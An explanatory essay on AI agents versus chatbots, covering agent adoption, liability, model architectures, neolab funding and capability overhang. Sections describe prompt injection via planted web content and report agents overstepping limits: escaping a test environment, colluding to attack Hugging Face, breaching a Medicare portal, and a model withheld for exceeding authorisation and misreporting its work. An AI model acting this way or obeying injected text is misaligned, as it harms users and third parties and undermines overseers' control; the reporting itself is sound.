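OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams hardly used Codex in January 2026, but by early April it produced about 20% of their tokens, and within another month about 75%. OpenAI was running training sessions at the time, and staff shared what worked. Many saved their instructions as "skills", reusable descriptions of a workflow that an agent can follow. In one week in June, 96.2% of Codex users at OpenAI used at least one skill, compared with 30.4% in other organisations and 25.7% of individual users.

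Johnston and colleagues argue that if only the model's ability mattered, people with the same model would use it in similar ways. The large differences between groups suggest that permissions, training and the way an organisation works also matter. They compare this with the electrification of factories, where owners first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and left everything else in place. The larger gains came decades later, when small motors let owners rearrange the factory floor.

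The argument is convincing that workers such as the lawyers can use agents, but it doesn't show that lack of skill is what holds other people back. OpenAI's workers also pay nothing for their tokens, have permission to connect their files, and work for the company that makes the product. Codex improved that spring too, so the lawyers might have switched without any training.

Users also have good reason to check an agent's work, since agents still fail at many long tasks. Giving an agent a job can save very little time if checking the result takes as long as doing the job.

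### Instructions hidden in a web page

Checking an agent's final result doesn't protect the user if the agent followed an attacker's instructions while it worked. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a document. The model reads everything as one continuous text, so it can mistake the attacker's instructions for the user's.

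OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of a model researching a holiday. An instruction planted in a comment on a listing might make the model recommend the wrong place to stay or give away the user's card details. A chatbot with no tools could at worst give bad advice here, but an agent with a payment card and an email account can act on the instruction before anyone sees it.

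Developers can make such attacks less likely to succeed. OpenAI trains its models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones, uses other AI systems to watch for attacks, and limits what the model's code can access. But in December 2025 it said that some attacks on AI browsers would probably persist (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). OpenAI compared the problem to scams, which people have reduced but never eliminated.

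The remaining protection comes largely from restricting the agent. Meta runs a separate program, Sentinel, which must approve anything Muse sends to the internet, and Muse can use a password without seeing it, according to Meta. OpenAI advises people to give agents narrow instructions and as little access as possible. In its Atlas browser, the agent worked on sensitive sites, such as a bank's, only while the user kept the tab open and watched. These measures make sense, but a user who has to watch the agent work gains little over using a chatbot.

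It is hard to say how much harm prompt injection has done. In November 2025, OpenAI had not yet seen attackers adopt it on a significant scale. The main reasons for caution at that point were the harm attackers could do and the difficulty of promising customers that it wouldn't happen.

### The incidents of 2026

The worst publicly known incidents of 2026 happened without an outside attacker. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which investigated, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating and that about 700 joined the attack. Sam Altman called it the "most severe event we've seen", according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

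An OpenAI agent had also breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident completely unacceptable, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI has since disclosed other cases, including a leak of 53 images from ChatGPT users.

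As ITPro points out, these incidents mostly came from OpenAI's internal evaluations, not from customers' use of its products. So they are weak evidence about how often a dot or Muse will misbehave while ordering groceries. But they show that capable agents can go well beyond what anyone authorised and that the developer may not notice for weeks. A hospital or bank could reasonably delay connecting an agent to its records for that reason alone.

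### Who pays for an agent's mistake?

An agent is not a legal person and has no money, so a person or company has to bear any loss it causes. Who bears the loss depends on the kind of mistake, and courts have had few chances to rule on the question.

Suppose an agent books a flight to Lisbon for June when the user asked for May. The airline has received a valid order from the customer's account. Most American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law under which software can form a binding contract even if nobody reviewed what it did. The customer would therefore probably owe the fare, unless the ticket was refundable. They could try to recover the money from the agent's provider, but providers' terms of service commonly limit such claims. Muse users who pay through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe, get free cover for lost or damaged goods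 and for some returns, which would help more with a mistaken purchase of goods than with a flight booked for the wrong month.

Businesses that use AI systems to serve customers are less able to blame others for the systems' mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. An agent that can issue refunds or change bookings exposes a company to the same kind of claim, and it can make more kinds of mistakes.

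The legal position is least settled for outsiders, who never agreed to any terms. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. No court has ruled on the allegation. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so it might help someone whose files an agent deleted, but not someone left with a useless ticket.

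This uncertainty favours chatbots. When a person reads the advice and makes the booking, there is usually little doubt about who made the decision.

### Have laboratories held agents back?

OpenAI has delayed a model because of safety concerns about how the model behaved as an agent. On 28 September 2026 it announced that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to the user. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It had also become less likely to give up before a task was finished. Jain described a trade-off, since an agent that pushes through obstacles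 is more useful but also more likely to push through one that someone put there on purpose.

OpenAI held back the model but launched dots the next day on the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Altman told CNBC that the new model was only "a little bit worse" on some evaluations.

In August, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had "critical" abilities in cyberattack, and it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. The model came out in September. Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards* reported that OpenAI also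 stopped some model development for two weeks that summer. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos only to approved organisations.

All of these decisions date from 2026, when agents were already on sale. There is much less evidence from the years when chatbots dominated. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly planning AI agent "Operator" for January launch* (2024), The Information reported in January 2025 that worries about prompt injection had delayed Operator, OpenAI's agent for using websites. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, had recently criticised Anthropic for releasing a similar agent without proper safeguards. OpenAI didn't confirm the reason for the delay and released Operator later that month.

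## Why do most companies still build on the same architecture?

The coding agents that companies copied from one another in 2025 run on the same kind of model as the first ChatGPT, a transformer that produces text one token at a time. Companies turned chatbots into agents by changing the post-training and the harness. Most startups rent their models, so their products use the same architecture too.

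The leading laboratories publish little about the design of their newest models, so the best evidence that they still share an architecture comes from people who have worked on them. Jerry Tworek, who led the development of o1, said after leaving OpenAI in January 2026 that all the major labs were optimising the same transformer technology, and that most users couldn't tell the best models apart. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* summarises why he thinks the labs stay with the transformer. Labs have to keep looking strong to hold on to users and justify what they spend on chips. Teams have fixed responsibilities, which makes it hard to start a project that cuts across them. Researchers are paid so well that few want to risk their jobs on an idea that may fail.

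### Why exploring is risky

In a second interview, Tworek compared AI models to airliners, which all look alike because airlines want the best aircraft at the lowest price. A lab that tries a fundamentally different design may lose customers to competitors that kept improving the usual one. Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026), a summary of the interview, describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off.

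Suppose it would cost a lab $2 billion to test a new architecture that has a 10% chance of working, and success would be worth $50 billion to the industry. The expected gain is $5 billion, so the industry would benefit from the attempt. But if competitors copy the discovery and the lab keeps only a fifth of its value, the lab's own expected gain is $1 billion, half of what it would spend. The lab would need to keep at least two-fifths of the value to break even.

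Tworek's argument therefore depends largely on how much of the benefit a company can keep from its own discoveries. But he also thinks OpenAI's early start on transformers, and later on large-scale reinforcement learning, gave it advantages that compounded, which weakens his argument. If a lead lasts that long, companies have more to gain from exploring than the airliner comparison suggests.

Tworek is a well-informed source, but not a neutral one. By the end of January he was seeking between $500 million and $1 billion for his own lab, Core Automation, which aims to build models that need 100 times less data, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. Rzeczpospolita's *Polski naukowiec z OpenAI chce zbudować własne imperium. Miliard dolarów na start* (2026) relays a Wired report that he had struggled to get resources for his next projects at OpenAI and had disagreed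 with its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

OpenAI did take at least one big risk while he was there, when it committed to reasoning models. By his account, they had no clear market at the time, and o1 was mostly good at puzzles. But o1 changed how OpenAI trained and used a language model, and OpenAI could build it on its existing architecture.

### Predictable returns and expensive tests

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as its developer spends more computation on training. If C is the amount of computation, the error is roughly proportional to

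C^(−0.05).

Ten times as much computation cuts the error by about 11%. The reduction is small but predictable, and OpenAI later forecast GPT-4's final error from much smaller training runs. This predictability reassures companies about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single run. Tworek agrees that scaling works and that a model reliably gets better at whatever its developers train it to do, but he doubts that it gets much better at anything else.

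A new architecture has no such record, and a small test isn't enough to establish one. Suppose C is now measured in multiples of the computation used in the smallest test, and the transformer's error is C^(−0.05) while the new design's is 0.9C^(−0.04). The new design starts with a 10% lower error, but the transformer improves slightly faster and overtakes it once both use about 38,000 times as much computation. A full-size model may need more than that. A new design can also start out worse than the transformer and improve faster, so a lab that tests only small models might reject a design that would have had a lower error at full size.

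Anthropic saw a similar reversal with its 2021 prompt of sample conversations, which made only the larger models better at writing code. Labs therefore test promising ideas at several model sizes, and the largest tests are expensive. Tworek said that machine-learning experiments now cost as much as Hollywood films. He suspects that continual learning, in which a model keeps learning while people use it, remains unsolved partly because the research needs large models and the few labs that can afford them have been busy with the proven approach.

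### The hardware lottery

Chips add to the transformer's advantage. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is the neural network itself. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but neural networks depend on multiplying large grids of numbers, which ordinary processors did slowly. Graphics chips (GPUs), designed for video games and animation, turned out to do it very well. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs.

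Hooker worried that specialised AI chips would make it more expensive to develop models outside the mainstream. In 2020 a new chip typically took two or three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and a manufacturer could recover the money only if people used the chip for more than three years. Chip designers therefore concentrated on models that were already selling. Capsule networks, an experimental design for recognising images, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's AI chips.

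The transformer fits this account well. Earlier networks for text processed a training document word by word, while a transformer processes every position at once, which uses more of a GPU's capacity. Engineers have since spent years tuning chips and software for it. But an architecture that suits the hardware also has a real advantage, because it gets more training for the same money. Hooker acknowledges it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different machines.

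### A small pool of researchers

The leading companies also hire from one another. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes them as a single, tightly connected ecosystem. Noam Shazeer, the Character.AI founder and one of the transformer's inventors, left Google again in 2026, this time for OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, moved from Google to Anthropic. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, was reportedly returning to OpenAI.

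Researchers who move between labs take with them a sense of which methods work, which probably makes the labs more alike. A researcher who has spent five years improving transformers is also most valuable to another company that uses them. However, Axios reports that top researchers care about the freedom to pursue their preferred technical approach as well as pay and computing power, and some have left to start companies with very different ideas.

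### State-space models

A transformer uses a mechanism called attention, which compares each token in a text with all the earlier ones. A text of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons, or 500,000 for 1,000 tokens and 5 billion for 100,000. This matters for agents, whose prompts grow with every tool call.

A state-space model instead keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it as each token arrives. In the simplest version,

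h_t = A·h_(t−1) + B·x_t,

where x_t is the new token, h_t is the updated summary, and A and B are grids of numbers that control how much of the old summary to keep and how much of the token to add. The work grows in proportion to the length of the text, so a text 100 times as long takes 100 times as much work, not 10,000 times. The drawback is that a fixed summary can't hold everything. If an agent read a booking reference 50,000 tokens ago, a transformer can still look it up, while a state-space model may have lost it.

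The best-known version is Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in December 2023. Mamba adjusts the update according to the token, which helps it keep important details. A version with about 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size. In 2024 researchers at Nvidia and several universities compared models with 8 billion parameters. Pure Mamba models did as well as a transformer on many tests but worse on those that required copying details from the prompt. A hybrid, in which about 7% of the layers used attention, beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points.

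Companies have since built much larger hybrids. AI21's Jamba 1.5 Large, released in August 2024, has 398 billion parameters and uses one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. So far, developers have mostly added Mamba to transformers instead of replacing them. Redesigning an architecture to suit existing chips can also get around the hardware lottery. For Mamba's second version, Dao and Gu rewrote its calculations to rely largely on the multiplications GPUs do best, which made its core two to eight times faster.

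### Text diffusion

A text diffusion model drafts a whole passage at once. A common version works like this:

1. The model starts with a reply made up entirely of blanks.
2. It predicts a word for every blank and keeps the predictions it is most confident about.
3. It predicts the remaining blanks again, now with more of the text in place.
4. It repeats this until no blanks remain.

An ordinary language model needs 1,000 passes to write 1,000 tokens, while a diffusion model might need 50. But words filled in on the same pass can be inconsistent. For the Lisbon trip, "Thursday 14 May" and "Friday 15 May" might both be good answers, and a model that fills in the weekday and the date separately could produce "Thursday 15 May".

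Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion, announced in May 2025, was impressively fast, writing nearly 1,500 tokens a second. It roughly matched Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small conventional model and one of Google's cheapest, on several coding tests. But it scored only 40% on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 57% for Flash-Lite.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that text diffusion could lose the hardware lottery, since companies might neglect it because their chips suit transformers. The danger is probably smaller than this suggests, because many text diffusion models use a transformer to fill in the blanks and so run on the same chips. They write in a different order from ordinary language models, however, and can't use some of the software shortcuts that engineers developed for writing from left to right.

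### Predicting the world in the abstract

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, does not believe that predicting text will lead to human-level intelligence. He accepts that language models are becoming very good at code and will probably be useful in many more fields, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. His company, AMI Labs, aims to build world models, which predict the consequences of an agent's actions.

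LeCun proposed the underlying design, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), in 2022. A video model that predicts every pixel spends much of its effort on details such as flickering light or moving leaves. JEPA first converts each scene into an abstract description, a list of numbers called an embedding, and predicts only the next embedding. If s is the embedding of the present scene, a the action, and s′ the embedding of what happens next, training reduces the distance

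‖P(s, a) − s′‖,

where P is the network that makes the prediction. There is an easy way to cheat, which is to give every scene the same embedding so that every prediction is correct. Much of the research on JEPA concerns ways to prevent this collapse.

A robot can use the trained network to plan. *RoboJEPA* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The software uses the network to predict the results of many sequences of actions, and scores each sequence by how close its predicted result comes to an image of the goal. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again.

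The strongest demonstration is still Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings of robots. It could then control robot arms in laboratories it had no data from, picking up and placing unfamiliar objects with success rates of 65% to 80%. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that planning each action took about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes for a model that generated pixels. Even at 16 seconds each, planning ten actions takes nearly three minutes, which is very slow for kitchen work.

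JEPA can work with language too. In December 2025, LeCun and colleagues published VL-JEPA, a 1.6-billion-parameter model for images and text. According to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*, it matched the best 2-billion-parameter models at visual understanding with 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. These are small models, and nobody has shown that a JEPA system can do the office work or programming that language models do.

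### Models of space

World Labs, founded by the computer-vision researcher Fei-Fei Li, uses the term "world model" differently. Its Atlas model, introduced in September 2026, can turn a single image into a detailed three-dimensional scene viewable from any angle, according to SiliconANGLE's *Fei-Fei Li's World Labs debuts Atlas*. World Labs offers it for tasks such as planning camera movements and preparing scenes for games.

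Li distinguishes between renderers, which make virtual worlds look right, simulators, which reproduce their physical structure, and planners, which predict what a robot should do. *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Li considers renderers the most commercially viable today but not reliable enough to teach robots much. Atlas is a useful product for designers, but a convincing picture of a hotel lobby doesn't show that a model can predict what would happen if a robot pushed over the luggage trolley.

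### Learning from experience

David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is betting on reinforcement learning without human data, which Silver calls a fossil fuel. He led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, which learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself, given only the rules. It overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips.

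Chess suits this method because a computer can simulate it perfectly and every game has a clear result. Most work has neither advantage, and rewards can be as sparse as they were for OpenAI's Universe agents. Labs already use part of Silver's method, reinforcement learning, but only after training a model on text. He would have to show that leaving out the human text eventually produces something better.

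The main attraction is that people seem to learn from far less data. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the online AI magazine Transformer, compares the 50 supervised hours required of new drivers in Florida with the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's self-driving cars have covered. At an average of 25 miles an hour, a new driver covers 1,250 miles in that time, about 160,000 times less than Waymo's cars. The comparison is unfair to Waymo, since the new driver has also had at least 15 years of practice at seeing and moving, but the gap is still enormous.

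Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, started another company of this kind, Oak Lab, in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, its long-term aim is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns in real time on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

### How much money is behind the alternatives?

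Investors have put billions of dollars into neolabs, which are research-led AI companies founded since about 2024, often to pursue approaches that the large laboratories neglect. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, written in August 2026 and updated in October, forecasts when each of six neolabs will first have a frontier model. A frontier model is one in the top five of a recognised index, though for a secretive lab, credible reports and the judgement of independent experts would also count.

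| Lab | Approach | Money raised | Median forecast | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | undisclosed | about $8 billion | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 |
| Reflection AI | language models anyone can download | about $4.6 billion | October 2031 | June 2028 to never |
| Thinking Machines | language models and tools for businesses | over $2 billion | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 |
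| Ineffable Intelligence | learning from experience | $1.1 billion | October 2036 | August 2029 to never |
| Discovery Loop | automating AI research | hundreds of millions of dollars | January 2038 | June 2029 to never |
| AMI Labs | world models | $1.03 billion | June 2039 | September 2030 to never |

The ranges are so wide that the exact medians mean little. The funding figures are also uncertain, and FutureSearch could firmly confirm only $2.13 billion of Reflection's total. Together the six labs have raised about $17 billion, less than OpenAI's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

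Only about an eighth of that money went to AMI Labs and Ineffable, the two that have openly rejected the usual approach. Other companies have also raised money for unusual research, including $1 billion for World Labs, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, and $180 million for Flapping Airplanes, which wants to train models on far less data. But Reflection and Thinking Machines make language models, so a good deal of neolab funding supports competition in the same kind of technology.

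Thinking Machines and Reflection use the established approach but haven't come close to the leaders. In October 2026, Thinking Machines' best models scored 25 and 26 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and Reflection's first model, Beam 1.0, scored 30. FutureSearch reported that the top five scored between 54 and 58. The leaders' advantage evidently comes from computing power, data and know-how as well as architecture. AMI Labs, Ineffable and Safe Superintelligence had not released any models by then.

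Investors in neolabs can make money even if language models keep improving. A larger company might buy the lab, which FutureSearch itself considers a substantial possibility, or world models might prove valuable in factories. FutureSearch therefore goes too far when it concludes that these investors must expect language models to stop improving. It reasons that OpenAI or Anthropic would otherwise build superintelligence before the neolabs had anything serious to offer. FutureSearch also admits that its measure hardly applies to AMI Labs, whose success might not show up on a text leaderboard. The forecasts are more useful for judging whether a neolab will soon compete with ChatGPT or Claude than whether its scientific idea is right.

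### The case for staying with transformers

The simplest reason is that the transformer has kept working. Since GPT-4, companies have extended language models to reasoning, tool use and long tasks without replacing it. Each improvement also builds on earlier ones, so a lab that starts again with another architecture has to match years of work on data, training methods and software before it can show any advantage.

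AI made very large gains in 2026, and there is no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic had abandoned the transformer. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem in mathematical analysis, as OpenAI described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

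These proofs are hard to reconcile with the strongest criticisms of language models. In January, Tworek said that current models become "hopeless" once they are stuck, because they can't update their knowledge after a failure. But solving a famous open problem takes many failed attempts, so an agent must be able to make some use of failure. It could do this by keeping notes in its prompt, without any lasting change to the model, so the proofs don't refute Tworek's narrower point about continual learning. They also have little bearing on LeCun's concern with the physical world.

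The success of transformers is also only limited evidence against the alternatives. The industry has spent vastly more on transformers than on JEPA or pure reinforcement learning, so transformers would probably be ahead even if another design could eventually do better. Mathematics also suits the present approach unusually well because a computer can check the answers.

For any one company, though, building on transformers looks like a sound bet, because further work on them brings large and fairly predictable returns, and no alternative has yet matched the leading models at general work. In July 2026 the magazine Transformer found little hard evidence that scaling would stop working soon, although critics have repeatedly predicted that language models would plateau.

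A large lab can also hedge by trying other designs while keeping its main product. Google DeepMind built Gemini Diffusion and has been developing models that simulate the world since at least early 2025. If a small project does well, Google has the chips and engineers to expand it quickly. This hedge is less useful for a design that does poorly in small tests and would overtake the transformer only at full size, because a company would have to spend a great deal on it before seeing evidence that it works.

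## How much model ability does a chat window leave unused?

A company can get more out of the same model by changing the product. People in AI call the unused ability a capability overhang, meaning the gap between what existing models could do with better tools and use, and what people actually use them to do. If the overhang was large during the chatbot years, the chat window left unused much of the ability that companies had already paid to develop, whereas if it was small, companies needed better models before they could build agents.

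Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised a related word, "unhobbling", in the *From GPT-4 to AGI* chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). Unhobbling a model means removing a limit on how people use or train it, so that they can use ability it already has. In his simplest example, early language models did much better on hard maths problems when users asked them to work step by step instead of answering immediately.

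Aschenbrenner thought much larger gains were available. He estimated that GPT-4 could make good use of only a few hundred tokens of reasoning on a problem, or a few minutes of human thought. At his assumed rate of 100 tokens a minute, a 40-hour week of thought is 240,000 tokens. An experiment with the board game Hex had found that a model with about 16 times as much computation during play could match one with ten times as much training. He reasoned that if language models followed a similar rule, 10,000 times as much thinking might be worth about 1,000 times as much training.

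But GPT-4 couldn't simply think for longer. Aschenbrenner admitted that models went off the rails after a while, and suggested that a little reinforcement learning might teach them to correct their errors. If an ability appears only after more training, the chat window wasn't what kept people from using it. It therefore helps to separate three kinds of gap:

- Interface losses: the model can do a task when it gets a clear and complete request, but does worse in conversation with a person.
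- Harness gains: the same model, with no further training, can do more when software gives it tools, files and a loop to act in.
- Training gains: nobody could have got the ability out of the model until its developer trained it further.

Here, overhang means only interface losses and harness gains. Aschenbrenner's list of unhobblings is broader. He includes training on human feedback because it brings out ability latent in the base model. That is reasonable when discussing base models, but it doesn't help to judge the chat window, because no change to the product could have brought out those abilities.

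### Scale and schlep

Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper drew a similar distinction a year earlier in Planned Obsolescence, between scale and "schlep". Scale means training larger models on more data with more computation, and doing so more efficiently. Schlep is the dull work of turning a model into a usable system, such as writing better prompts, adding fact-checking steps, connecting a web browser and a lot of ordinary software engineering. They compared the language model to an engine and the finished system to a car.

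Cotra and Piper credited scale with most of the progress up to 2023. On college-level multiple-choice tests, they gave GPT-2 an F-minus and GPT-4 a B-plus. But they expected major economic change over the following decade even if nobody trained a model larger than GPT-4, because so much schlep, the tedious work of making models useful, was left to do.

They also argued that schlep adds more to better models. Step-by-step prompting works only on fairly large models and helps the largest most, much as a scratchpad is more useful to a brilliant mathematician than to a six-year-old. If so, the overhang should grow as models improve, unless products improve too.

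Schlep, as Cotra and Piper use the term, only partly overlaps with overhang, because it includes collecting specialised data and training the model on it. They distinguish expensive ways to improve a system from cheap ones, and some of the cheap ones give the model new abilities.

### Gains expressed as training compute

It is hard to say whether ten more points on a maths test are worth more than ten on a coding test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, got round this by converting every improvement into training computation. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, works like this:

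1. Take a model trained with an amount of computation C, and measure its score on a test.
2. Add the improvement, such as a calculator or a better prompt, and measure the new score.
3. Estimate how much computation, C′, it would take to train a model that reached the new score without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Toolformer's developers trained the 6.7-billion-parameter model to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On some tests of facts and arithmetic, it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. On those tests, then, learning to use tools helped more than a 20-fold increase in training computation would have. Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed helped more than a fivefold increase would have.

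| Technique | Extra training, as a share of the original | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | none | over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | none | over 9 on many tests | 10 times |
| LATS, an agent harness | none | over 10 on a coding test | about 80 times |
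| Toolformer | about 0.1% | over 20 on some tests | the same |
| InstructGPT | about 0.3% | over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | the same |

These numbers shouldn't be taken too literally. InstructGPT's figure doesn't mean that it is as capable in general as a model with 3,900 times its training. The figure is so high because more text prediction does very little to teach a base model to follow instructions, so matching a little of the right training would take an enormous amount of text prediction.

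Davidson and colleagues used results from the papers that introduced each technique and ran no experiments themselves. The researchers who introduced a technique probably chose tests where it did well. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate and left open how much the techniques would add when combined.

More basically, the table includes gains that users can get in a chat window by typing solved examples or "think step by step". Only some of the gains require a different product, and LATS, the method that most clearly does, made each use about 80 times as expensive. Harnesses have also become much more complex since 2023, as Gundlach, Brown and colleagues point out, so newer comparisons are more useful for judging what a harness adds.

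### What gets lost between the model and the user

People using a chatbot can get much worse results than the model would produce alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 people in the UK read short medical scenarios and imagined they were the patient. They had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ through a chat window. The rest used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

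When the researchers gave the models the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversations with participants, the models named one about 69% of the time, and the participants' final answers included one less than 34.5% of the time. More than half of the drop therefore came after a model had named a relevant condition.

The transcripts help explain both steps. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those users added symptoms later. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third were right, which made it hard for users to pick out the good suggestions. Two people described the same type of brain haemorrhage in nearly the same words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the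 other to seek emergency care.

Participants without a chatbot did better at naming conditions than those with one, and about equally well at choosing a level of care, even though the models on their own could name the right condition almost every time.

On the choice of care, though, the models alone were right only 56.3% of the time, while participants who used them were right less than 44.2% of the time. The gap on this decision, which matters most to a patient, was about 12 points, far smaller than the 60-point gap on naming conditions, because the models were worse at choosing care to begin with.

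The study can't show how much of the loss was due to the chat window. The models working alone read scenarios that doctors had carefully written. A real patient has to decide which symptoms to mention, and would have to do the same on the phone to a nurse. A chatbot that asked questions the way a doctor does might recover much of the loss without a new interface. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting information from people.

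### Requests that arrive in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) isolated one likely cause, that people often reveal what they want a little at a time. The researchers took 600 tasks that a computer could score, including coding and word problems, and split each into pieces. A language model then played a user who gave at most one piece per message.

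In one of the problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but two melt every 15 minutes. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. A model that is given the 20 and the 60 first can easily answer three hours, and then has to abandon that answer when it is given the melting rate.

Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance was 39% lower when a request was split over several messages. When the same pieces arrived together in one message, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explained little of the drop. Splitting a request over just two messages was enough to lower performance. The two reasoning models in the test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

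Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times to see whether the models had lost ability or consistency. They defined a model's aptitude as the 90th percentile of its scores, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability more than doubled. The models' best attempts were still usually good, so most of this loss counts as overhang.

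"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" attributed much of the drop in performance when a request is spread over several messages to models answering too early, filling in missing details with guesses and then relying on their earlier answers. Agents have similar trouble with their own mistakes, but a chat user can escape it easily. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93% with the original request and 59% with the request in pieces. Restating everything at the end of the conversation raised the score to 77%, recovering about half of the loss. Putting all the pieces into a single opening message gave 91%. Someone whose Lisbon itinerary has gone wrong after ten messages should therefore probably open a new chat and write out the whole request.

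In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) blame the loss on a mismatch between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than on unreliability in the models. They report a method that greatly reduces the loss. Both explanations imply that the models could do most of these tasks, so the disagreement matters more for how to fix the problem than for how much ability goes unused.

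Laban and colleagues expected real conversations to go worse than their simulated ones, and the medical study somewhat supports this. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people did. But a real user might notice a wrong answer and object, while Laban's simulated user only supplied the next piece of information.

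### Long replies and mental effort

In *Precision Proactivity*, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2025) paid 34 finance and accounting professionals to value a fictional tyre manufacturer in merger talks. The professionals had up to ten hours and the help of a GPT-4o chatbot. Experts graded 101 parts of each valuation. The users' messages averaged 34 words, and the model's replies averaged 404.

The researchers used the transcripts to estimate two kinds of mental load. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the task, and extraneous load comes from how information is presented, for example when a reply goes off topic. They then estimated how each related to the quality of the work, which the experts had graded from 0 to 5. A one-standard-deviation increase in the use of AI-written material went with a grade about 0.35 points higher. The same increase in extraneous load went with a grade about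 0.47 points lower, roughly three times the figure for intrinsic load.

Quality suffered most when the model switched to a part of the valuation the user hadn't asked about. Less experienced people gained more from the model's material, but also lost more when the conversation was disorganised. Once a conversation became disorganised, it tended to stay that way.

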